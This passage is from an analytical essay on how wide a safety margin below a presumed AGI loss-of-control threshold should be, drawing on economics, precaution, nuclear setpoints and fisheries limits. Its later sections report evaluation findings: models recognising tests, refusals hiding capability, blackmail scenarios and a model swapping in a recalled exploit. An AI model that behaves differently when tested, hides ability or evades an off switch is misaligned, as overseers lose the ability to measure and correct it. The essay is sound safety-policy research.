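AI developers sometimes reason like these savers, arguing that since safety research is improving, they can go further now and correct any problems later. Epstein's mathematics does not rule out this reasoning for steps that leave people able to make the corrections, but it does not support a step that might take that ability away.

Harms that build up gradually are a harder case. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled a substance whose damage depends on how much people have consumed in total. People who expect to learn more have a reason to postpone sacrifices until they know which are necessary. They also have a reason to cut back early, because they will respond to what they learn and so may carry more risk later. The second reason outweighs the first only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is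 more than twice absolute risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must be below 1 to meet this condition. Gollier and colleagues call such conditions restrictive but plausible.

Social dependence on AI builds up in much the same way. The case from the economics of learning is therefore stronger for stopping before a real threshold than for slowing down when change is gradual and has no threshold.

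### What people could learn while they wait

These models mostly assume that information arrives with time. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting, whereas biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it. Dependent learning strengthens the case for *some* development. *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (Charlier, 1997) shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment yields the information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

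An exploratory well is useful because the driller can still decide not to exploit the field. AI companies can say that they are drilling such wells, since nobody can test a system that does not exist. Scher and colleagues would partly agree, because they expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in very advanced systems, but they also expect that humanity could not recover from failure at that level. If people find out that AGI is unsafe only by losing control of it, they learn too late to change the decision, and in the example such knowledge is worth nothing. Dependent learning therefore supports taking small, recoverable steps below the threshold much better than it supports crossing it.

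It also limits what a pause can achieve. If nothing researchers could discover below the threshold would tell them about systems above it, they would learn no more from a long pause than from a short one. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A margin is therefore justified as a way to learn only if safety research advances while capabilities stay where they are, and only if the results carry over to stronger systems. The findings of Anthropic's safety agents did not transfer cleanly even to full-sized models, and the jump to AGI may be much larger.

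Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the key purpose of holding capabilities back is to allow safety research on actual AI systems, including research done by AI. On his rough figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. Barnett and Scher would halt until the field has justified confidence that it can continue safely, even if that takes decades. They and Carlsmith disagree partly about the odds. Slow research is a reason to keep waiting if building now is a terrible bet, but if it is already a good bet, what people learn in each further year has to justify the delay.

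Delay can destroy options as well as preserve them. The OECD chapter notes that climate policy involves two irreversibilities. Governments cannot recover the money they spend on controls, and they cannot undo the warming if they wait. AI policy has a similar pair. Scher and colleagues warn that a halt would become harder to verify the longer governments put it off, because of faster feedback in AI research, the spread of hardware and new chip suppliers. So postponing AGI keeps the choice open, but governments may lose that choice if they put off building the means to stop it. Barnett and Scher call those means an "off switch", and argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want the switch available.

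### The precautionary principle

Calculating quasi-option value requires probabilities, and the 0.5% in the example was only an assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes such principles as one way to choose when people cannot assign probabilities or do not know all the possible outcomes. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That would support keeping AI capabilities a margin below AGI even without an estimate of where the threshold lies.

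Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a rule "leads in no direction at all". Acting and doing nothing both carry risks, so the rule forbids both, along with everything in between.

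Building AGI might end in extinction, but not building it would leave people exposed to pandemics or wars that safe AI might have helped prevent. A halt could also go badly wrong, because the institutions enforcing it would hold great power. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, rate its risks of lost control, misuse and war as low, but its risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. Anyone who argues only that AGI might be catastrophic has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't also rule out a safety margin.

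The best replies narrow the principle. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrows from John Rawls three conditions under which it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case: people lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner also counts only realistic threats, so a far-fetched disaster from being cautious does not cancel a serious one from going ahead.

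A margin below AGI meets the first condition fairly well. It meets the second if Aguirre is right that weaker systems can supply nearly all the benefits people want, but Carlsmith suspects that people would give up more than Aguirre thinks. Sunstein's objection still partly applies to the third. If a halt could realistically produce a permanent world dictatorship, the cautious option also has an unacceptable outcome, and people have to compare the two dangers. Gardiner's version therefore supports a margin only if governments can enforce it without giving anyone that much power.

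Some philosophers doubt that any single rule captures good precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. This fits the idea of a safety margin, since a captain who is unsure of the ship's position can keep well clear of the rocks without a general theory of risk.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a narrower rule, that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. An off switch for AI would be such an option. It would cost much less than stopping now, so people who disagree about the odds could still agree to build it. But they would have to use it before AI could defeat it, and they would still need a safety margin because nobody knows exactly when that would be.

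## How wide the margin must be

Engineers, fisheries scientists and climate researchers have had to set an action level short of a danger without knowing exactly where the danger begins. They differ over which uncertainties the margin should cover, and for AI that choice matters more than how the margin is calculated.

### Margins in other fields

In structural engineering, a *safety factor* is the largest load a structure can bear without failing, divided by the largest load anyone expects to put on it. A beam that would fail under 30 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 15 has a safety factor of 2. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues list five things the factor protects against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, mistakes in the theory of how structures fail, kinds of failure nobody has thought of, and human error. Engineers can collect statistics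 on loads and materials but have no useful statistics on failures nobody has thought of, which is one reason Hansson and colleagues would keep safety factors even where engineers can calculate a probability of failure.

A safety margin for loads can be a ratio because a load of zero means no load. Most scales of AI ability have an arbitrary zero, so dividing a score by 2 means little, and a margin on these scales has to be a number of points.

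Nuclear engineers work in this way. Under US law, in the words collected by eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a reactor's automatic protection must correct a problem *before* the reactor exceeds a safety limit. It is not enough for the protection to start at the limit. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011), written for a small reactor that the company was designing, shows how to find the right setting by working backwards from the danger. Below the safety limit, engineers place an "analytical limit". The gap between the two allows for errors in their models of the reactor and for the time the equipment takes to respond, during which the pressure may still be rising. They then calculate the setpoint, the reading at which the protection should start:

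setpoint = analytical limit − (instrument uncertainty + extra margin)

In the company's example, the analytical limit is a pressure of 1,047.0 pounds per square inch. The sensor and its electronics have seven sources of random error, and the largest errors come from the surroundings (27.5) and drift between calibrations (13.75). The seven errors add up to about 52, but independent errors rarely all go in the same direction, so the engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 31.4. They add in full any error that always goes in the same direction, which they call a bias. They then subtract the 31.4 and an extra margin of 55.0, chosen by engineering judgement, from the limit to get 960.6. The discretionary part of this margin is larger than the calculated part, even in an industry with decades of data on its instruments.

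*Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, distinguishes the setpoint from the pressure at which the protection actually starts. The setpoint is a fixed number, but the actual pressure is that number plus an unknown error. The same would be true of an action level for AI. Governments could set it at a score of 165, but the true ability of the model that triggers the rule might be well above or below that level.

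Fisheries scientists have a danger at the bottom of their scale instead of the top. ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, advises governments on fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic. It estimates a limit, *B*lim, below which a stock may produce too few young, and then sets a higher precautionary level, *B*pa:

*B*pa = *B*lim × exp(1.645 × *σ*)

Here *σ* is the uncertainty in the estimate of how many fish there are, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a bell curve on one side. Comparing a stock with *B*pa shows whether scientists can be at least 95% sure that it is above the limit, as Magnusson explains in the documentation for software that calculates these levels. For northern hake, *B*lim is 61,563 tonnes of spawning females and *σ* is 0.147, so *B*pa is 78,405 tonnes, which is 27% higher than *B*lim.

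This formula allows for errors in counting the fish but not for errors in *B*lim itself, which is a serious gap. Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022), in *Workshop on ICES Reference Points (WKREF1)*, report considerable uncertainty in estimates of *B*lim. For about half of the stocks they analysed, the estimated limit was less than a tenth of the stock's unfished size, which is low by international standards. In simulations of 68 stocks, the council's standard rule for advising on catches was the least robust of the general rules tested when its assumptions about how stocks reproduce were wrong. It led to the highest risk of stocks falling below the limit and the smallest long-term catches.

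When Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed "planetary boundaries" in 2009, they allowed for uncertainty about the danger point. They inferred from the distant past that large ice sheets became possible once carbon dioxide had fallen to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. They set the boundary at the cautious end of that range, 350, when the atmosphere already contained 387. Humanity had already passed the boundary, which may make it seem useless, but if the range is right, the only reason to move it would be convenience.

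### Carrying the method over to AI

A margin for AI needs three parts.

margin = allowance for uncertainty + ability found later + growth while stopping

The allowance for uncertainty covers both where the threshold is and how accurately we can measure a model's distance from it. The fisheries formula is incomplete because it leaves out uncertainty about the threshold.

The ability found later is the extra ability that elicitation may reveal after the tests. Users keep discovering better prompts, tools and ways of using computing time on a finished model. These discoveries almost never lower the estimate of its ability, so the error runs in one direction, like a bias in a reactor sensor, and should be added to the sum in full.

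Growth while stopping corresponds to the reactor's response time. Companies and governments need time to notice that a model has reached the action level, agree on what that means and halt the work, and frontier capabilities keep growing until the work stops.

The following numerical example uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The example combines these reported figures with an invented threshold and invented error sizes, because nobody knows at what score, if any, humans would begin to lose control.

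Suppose the best estimate of the threshold is 190 points, with a standard deviation of 8. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, later elicitation adds 4, and stopping takes six months.

1. The combined standard deviation is √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5. Multiplying by 1.645 for a one-sided 95% margin gives 14 points.
2. Elicitation adds 4 points.
3. Six months of growth at 14 points a year adds 7.

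The margin is 14 + 4 + 7 = 25 points, so the action level is 165. Today's best model is already 9 points above that level.

On these assumptions, if the model scores 174 and has 4 hidden points of ability, the chance that it has already reached the threshold is about 8%. If developers decided today to stop and needed the full six months, that chance would rise to about 28% by the time they finished.

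Some parts of the margin are easier to reduce than others. Perfect measurement would reduce the margin by less than one point, because squaring the errors makes the larger one dominate. Halving the uncertainty about the threshold would reduce it by nearly 6 points, as would cutting the response time from six months to one. A faster response requires prior agreement on who can order a halt, what evidence is enough and how the order takes effect, but no scientific discovery. By shortening the response time, the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher recommend would make it safe to set the action level higher.

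The square-root rule also assumes that the errors are independent, and here they may not be. Suppose the index gives too little weight to long-range planning. A model that is unusually good at planning would then be more capable than its score suggests, and experts who estimated the threshold from the scores of earlier, poorer planners would have put it too high. Both errors would make the margin look wider than it is. Adding the two standard deviations directly, as nuclear engineers do when errors share a cause, raises the allowance from 14 points to 18 and lowers the action level to 161.

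Growth could be the largest part of the margin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculated how fast Anthropic's models improved between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, they gained 16 points in 134 days, about 2.7 times the company's pace between early 2024 and early 2025. If the whole frontier moved at 2.7 times its trend of 14 points a year, six months would add 19 points instead of 7, and the action level would fall to 153. The paper also proposes that companies share an alarm for AI-driven research, triggered when progress runs at five times the old trend for at least three months. At that speed, six months of growth would add 35 points, and the action level would be 137.

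The margin must be widest when AI is speeding up its own development, which is also when a company would find it hardest to stop. An action level based on the old trend would be too high by the time anyone could confirm that the trend had changed.

Progress also comes in jumps. A single release raised the record on Epoch's index by 5 points, from 169 to 174, which is more than four months' growth at the trend rate. The action level therefore has to apply to the next model's forecast score.

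The index is a weak basis for a rule. Anterola and colleagues use it to measure the *rate* of progress, and they argue that it can be informative about this even if it misses important abilities. That argument does not cover a fixed limit, which depends on the *level*. They also point out that a score can change with the software around a model and the computing time the model receives. Like any average, the index can hide dangerous combinations of abilities, so an actual limit would need several scales, or one much more closely tied to the danger.

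### What the stakes add

So far the 95% figure has come from habit. A 5% chance of impairing a fish stock may be acceptable, because a stock can often recover. Whether a 5% chance of losing control of AI is acceptable depends on what people would gain by taking it.

Let each further point of capability be worth *b*, and let crossing the threshold cost *L*. The *hazard rate*, *h*(*x*), is the chance per point that the next small step beyond capability *x* crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step has. The step brings a gain of *b* and an expected loss of *h*(*x*) × *L*, so developers should stop where

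*h*(*x*) = *b* / *L*

For a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the hazard rate is

*h*(*x*) = *φ*(*z*) / (*σ* × [1 − *Φ*(*z*)]), where *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ* is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The table uses the same invented threshold of 190 and shows where developers should stop. It leaves out measurement error, which would add about one point to each margin.

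| Loss from crossing, in points of capability (*L*/*b*) | Standard deviation | Margin for the threshold alone | Margin with elicitation and growth | Action level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 22 | 33 | 157 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 28 | 39 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 41 | 52 | 138 |

Making the stakes ten times higher moves the action level by only 6 points, because a bell curve falls so steeply that lowering the level by a few points makes the risk ten times smaller. Doubling the uncertainty moves the level by 19 points. If the bell curve is right, people who disagree about how bad it would be to lose control of AI could still settle on similar limits, provided they agreed on where the threshold probably lies and how well they know it.

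The same formula shows how bad crossing the threshold would have to be for the 95% rule to give the right margin. With a standard deviation of 8, the rule stops developers about 13 points below the best estimate of the threshold, where the hazard rate is about 1.4% per point. Stopping there is right only if crossing would be about 74 times as bad as gaining one point of capability would be good. At the recent trend, the frontier gains 74 points in a little over five years. So the 95% margin suits someone who thinks losing control of AI would be about as bad as giving up five years of progress. Anyone who thinks the loss might be permanent, or might include extinction, needs a wider margin.

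The hazard rate is the chance of crossing the threshold at the next step given that nobody has crossed it so far, so it already accounts for models having reached 174 while people kept control. Developers may cite that record to argue that the threshold must be higher than pessimists feared, but the hazard rate at 174 is still about 0.7% per point. At that rate, the next point would be worth having only if the harm from crossing were less than about 145 times the point's value.

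This rule treats *b* as constant, but a point might be worth far more if it brought a cure for a common cancer, and far less if it only helped one company overtake another. The rule also leaves out the value of what people could learn by waiting, known as quasi-option value. Including it would widen the margin.

### When the answer is unstable

The agreement between people with different views of the stakes depends on the bell curve, and nobody has evidence that uncertainty about the threshold follows one. A bell curve is a natural choice when an error is the sum of many small, independent mistakes, but an estimate of the AI threshold could be wrong because of one large mistake about how people lose control. For example, the estimate might assume that a system needs good general judgement to defeat its overseers, when skill at hacking and a large number of copies would be enough. The possibility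 of such mistakes puts more probability far from the best estimate, which makes the curve *heavy-tailed*.

A standard example is Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. The next table compares its margins with those of the bell curve, for the threshold alone. Both distributions have a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 8.

| Loss from crossing, in points of capability (*L*/*b*) | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed curve |
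|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 75 |

The two curves require almost the same margin for a loss of 1,000 points, but for a loss of 100,000 points the heavy-tailed curve requires more than twice the margin that the bell curve does. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds only 5 or 6 points to the margin under the bell curve, but multiplies the margin by about 1.8 under the heavy-tailed curve. No one can determine from data which curve to use, because the two differ most where observations would be rarest. A reactor engineer can test hundreds of sensors and plot their errors, but there is at most one threshold for AI, and nobody has knowingly observed it.

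Taken literally, the margin of 75 points is far too wide. It would put the action level at 115, below the score of about 122 that Anterola and colleagues read off for Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's version of the index. That model dates from early 2024, and people have since used much stronger ones without losing control of them. A threshold at 115 is therefore no longer credible, and a sensible planner would cut off the lower part of the curve. The cut should fall some way below the present frontier, because some harms from recent models may not have appeared yet.

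At a score of 174, the hazard rate is about 0.7% per point under the bell curve and 0.3% under the heavy-tailed one. Under either curve, developers with a threshold estimate of 190 should already have stopped if the harm from crossing is more than about 310 times the benefit of one more point. The shape of the tail determines how far below the estimate the action level should have been, but it has much less effect on whether going further now is a good idea.

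### Recommendations from Berkeley

The most direct advice on margins for AI comes from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. It tells developers and regulators to "leave some margin of safety" because estimates of risk are uncertain, tests don't reveal everything a model can do, and the dangers are growing in number and scale. These reasons overlap with the parts of the formula above. The paper deals mainly with specific dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and only partly with loss of control. For systems that might copy themselves without permission, it would set the threshold "several levels prior" to that ability, but it does not define a level.

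Raman and colleagues are most concrete about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Where a company would treat human expert ability as the red line, they suggest setting the threshold well below it, for instance halfway to expert level. They suggest this especially for models with published weights, which users can easily train further.

A limit set halfway to expert level is in effect a safety factor of 2, and like other ratios it depends on the baseline. Suppose experts score 70% on a test of laboratory skills and novices with an internet connection score 30%. Half of the expert score is 35%, which is barely better than a novice, while the midpoint between novice and expert is 50%. A rule would have to specify which it meant. The midpoint seems closer to the purpose, because Raman and colleagues want to compare models with what people can already do without AI. They also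 warn against thresholds so low that any detectable improvement counts as intolerable, since developers would then have a reason not to look for small improvements.

When measurements are uncertain, a developer can check whether a model's average measured effect is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. If the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend running a larger study to narrow it.

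Whether a model passes can depend on whether the average result or its confidence interval is compared with the threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's biological trials, help from Claude Opus 4.5 improved scores for written laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2 that the company had registered in advance. The model passed on the average. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, but the trials were so small that the interval would very probably have included 2, and the Berkeley rule would then have required a larger study. Larger studies quickly become expensive, because halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many participants.

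This rule is clearly better than comparing averages, but it doesn't say whether the developer may continue training during the larger study. A developer who may continue has a reason to keep the results inconclusive, so a rule based on a safe margin would have to make the developer wait. Like the fisheries formula, this rule also leaves the position of the threshold open, because adding participants reduces uncertainty about what the model can do but not about how much ability is dangerous.

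Raman and colleagues would also reject part of the calculation with *b* and *L*. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. They allow regulators to weigh risks against benefits only at lower levels of risk. This position on outcomes is coherent, but it is not enough to set an action level. Every level of capability carries some chance of having crossed the threshold, and someone has to decide how small that chance must be.

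### Is the precision false?

The calculations above rest on a threshold that nobody has measured and standard deviations that nobody can check. A critic can say that a margin of 25 points is therefore still a guess, and that the arithmetic makes it worse because officials may trust a calculated number more than an admitted guess. A company that wants a narrow margin can also choose a small standard deviation and present the result as science.

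*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable" and warns that strict limits on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts generally agreed that thresholds should be justified and should account for uncertainty, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. Even with long records of catches, ICES may be badly wrong about the limit behind its precautionary level for hake, though it publishes that level to the nearest tonne.

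The main reply is that a company that skips the calculation still relies on guesses. If it trains a model beyond 174, it is acting on some view of where the threshold is and how bad crossing it would be, even if nobody writes that view down. Running the calculation backwards makes the view explicit. Suppose a company accepts the estimate of 190, the 4 points for elicitation and the six months to stop, and still claims to be 95% safe at 174. After subtracting 11 points for elicitation and growth, it has 5 points left to cover all of its uncertainty. Measurement error uses up nearly all of that, so the company would have to know where the threshold is to within a standard deviation of about half a point, which nobody can claim to know. If the company instead accepts a standard deviation of 8, its best estimate of the threshold has to be at least 199, and critics can ask for the evidence behind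 that estimate.

Used this way, a rough calculation can show that a margin is too narrow even when it can't show how wide the margin should be. The inputs can be off by a good deal without changing the conclusion. But the reply works only against people who accept some estimate of the threshold. Someone who puts it at 250 will consider 174 comfortably safe, and no formula for the margin can resolve that disagreement.

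Nuclear regulators have a procedure for numbers that nobody can estimate well. Under the standard that NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses, engineers must normally have enough data to be 95% confident that their allowance covers 95% of cases. When they have too little data, they must choose a defensible bound, document their reasons, and include it in the calculation like any other term, rather than omitting the term or setting it to zero. The equivalent for AI would be for each developer to publish its bounds for the threshold, elicitation and response time before training a model, so that outsiders could challenge them and the developer could not adjust them after seeing the model's score.

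Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest that companies use risk estimates to help decide where to set capability limits, though not as the only consideration, and then base their decisions mainly on those limits. A developer who has set an action level of 165 with the help of a rough calculation does not need to repeat the calculation for each new model, and so has fewer chances to argue for a higher number.

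The critic is largely right when the stakes are very high and the tail of the curve is unknown. Switching from a bell curve to a heavy-tailed one raised the margin from 33 points to 75, and more careful arithmetic would not have shown which curve was correct. Albertsen and colleagues address a comparable case, in which the records of a fish stock do not show clearly where reproduction begins to fail. They recommend setting the limit at a fixed share of the unfished stock, between 10% and 25% depending on the biology of the species, instead of estimating that point from the data. Berkeley's halfway rule is a similar convention. It is cruder than a formula, but a company cannot weaken it by overstating its certainty.

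## How well capabilities can be predicted and measured

A crude convention such as Berkeley's halfway rule makes sense if people measure AI capabilities badly but is wasteful otherwise. In 2025 and 2026, developers and evaluators published a good deal of relevant evidence about what the next model will be able to do, what an existing model could do with more help, whether test results reflect real ability, and how quickly a safe margin can disappear.

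We can compare these errors using the invented threshold of 190 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its margin of 25 points: 14 for uncertainty, 4 for ability that people discover later, and 7 for growth during the six months it takes to stop. There is no agreed method for turning evidence about AI into such numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk assessment in the nuclear and aerospace industries depends on specifying the possible failures in advance, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. Any correction to the 25 points is therefore rough, though some corrections are clearly larger than others.

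### Predicting the next model

Companies first train a language model to predict text, in a stage they call pretraining, and only afterwards train it to answer questions or operate a computer. The text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and log-perplexity scores the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

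log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 0.1, which has a negative natural logarithm of 2.30. Dividing by the three tokens gives a score of 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

In a November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki published the company's scores on held-out text, mostly its own internal code. The third column of the table converts these scores into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

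| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

An improvement of ten percentage points took the models from fluent conversation to research mathematics. Pachocki had not found this obvious beforehand. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

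One reason is that log-perplexity is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a new model gives the right step a probability of 50% where the old one gave it 1%. Log-perplexity would then fall by only about 0.004. A slight improvement at predicting punctuation could lower it by the same amount, and nobody can tell from the average which happened.

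Log-perplexity can also rank two models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity improves only if its accuracy rises correspondingly. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 70% has a log-perplexity of 0.53. A successor that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident scores 0.70, which is worse. A limit on log-perplexity alone could therefore block the less accurate model and allow the more accurate one.

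Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare across companies, because developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. thezvi points out that they also split text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same file equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 200, a company that splits the file into 250 tokens reports 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 200 reports 1.00. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests that other companies report bits per byte, which would remove the effect of token length but not the differences in data.

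Nobody also knows the floor, the lowest error any model could reach, but it is above 0 because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor is 0.60, the step from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error, and a step from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remains. If the floor is 0.30, those two steps remove about 25% and 17%. The next drop of 0.08 could therefore be as large an advance as the one from GPT-4 to a model that solves open problems, or considerably smaller.

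The curve may be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and other readers suspect that OpenAI did not correct for a change, made after GPT-4, in how it split text. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. If Ord is right, the steep fall in 2026 is less impressive than it looks. The mathematical results would still be real, but their arrival would be even harder to infer from the curve.

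These figures suggest a minimum margin of about 0.06 for a limit on log-perplexity. Suleyman says Microsoft's 0.819 is in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, Sol is only about 0.06 from the model that began to solve open problems, and a narrower margin would not protect against surprises. The distance from 0.76 to the top of Pachocki's next window is also 0.06.

Unforeseen abilities make it less certain where the threshold is on the Epoch index, because a model might acquire a dangerous skill at a score that everyone thought safe. Raising the standard deviation from 8 points to 12 to account for this would widen the margin by 6 points, to 31. The evidence supports an increase, but the figure of 12 is a guess.

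### Ability found after training

Elicitation works because a single quick answer uses little of what a trained model can do. With tools, the model can run a calculation instead of guessing the result. Software around it can divide a long job into steps, store notes and restart failed attempts. With more reasoning time, it can try several approaches and check each one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the attempts are independent and the model can recognise success, then 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, with no change to the model.

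OpenAI's models show how large these gains can become. According to thezvi, the company's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Almost all of its progress in that period came from later training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. Pachocki says OpenAI pursued this shift because GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps. He also acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering log-perplexity. A limit on log-perplexity would therefore not have constrained most of the growth in those years.

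More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model got further in simulated network attacks the more tokens it could use, up to the limit of 100 million. AISI expected it to improve beyond that limit. Later in 2026, AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable models seem and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

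A test's token limit can determine whether a model passes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI stopped models at 2.5 million tokens for one of its regular measures of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, its median run took 73.1 million tokens. With the lower limit, the model would almost certainly have failed every time, and testers might have concluded that it was far from being able to break in.

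Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which the expert baseline is 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%, which OpenAI regards as a conservative upper bound. The expert baseline falls between these two scores, so the test doesn't show whether the model matches experts.

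Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had read about old flaws in training. In one task it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws that became public after the training data ended. On that version, the model still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws, so having read about the flaws in training does not explain its improvement over Sol.

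The 4 points allowed for all this look too few. The frontier rose by 14 points a year, or about 17 points between September 2024 and late 2025. If OpenAI's models kept pace, nearly all of their gain came from work done after pretraining. Replacing the 4 points with 17 widens the margin from 25 points to 38 and lowers the action level to 152.

That is the right order of magnitude for a model with published weights, because anyone with enough computing power can keep training it for years. It is probably too much for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because a rule could treat a large new round of training as a new model and require a new decision. The allowance would then only have to cover better prompts, better tools and longer reasoning, and a figure nearer 4 may be enough.

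### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure this *evaluation awareness* by counting how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. The rates in the next table come from the GPT-6 Astra system card and from *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

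| Model | Setting | Share of samples showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Apollo's tests, 2025 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of OpenAI employees' coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of OpenAI employees' coding tasks | 9.6% |

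The figure for GPT-5 counts only awareness of being tested for *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Within each pair of comparable tests, the newer model noticed it was being tested more often. Models suspected a test much less often in the replays of real work than in Apollo's scenarios, which suggests that realistic tests help. They also suspected a test in 0.76% of the original conversations, which were not tests.

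Models may also recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows. Anthropic found that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 the company withheld the full results of some extreme scenarios, including blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained that the model often said it was being tested, and probably recognised the scenarios even when it did not say so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

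So far, the measured effects of test awareness on behaviour are modest. Apollo found no consistent link between awareness and deception when it compared samples of GPT-5 within the same scenario. In OpenAI's replays of 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement. However, Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

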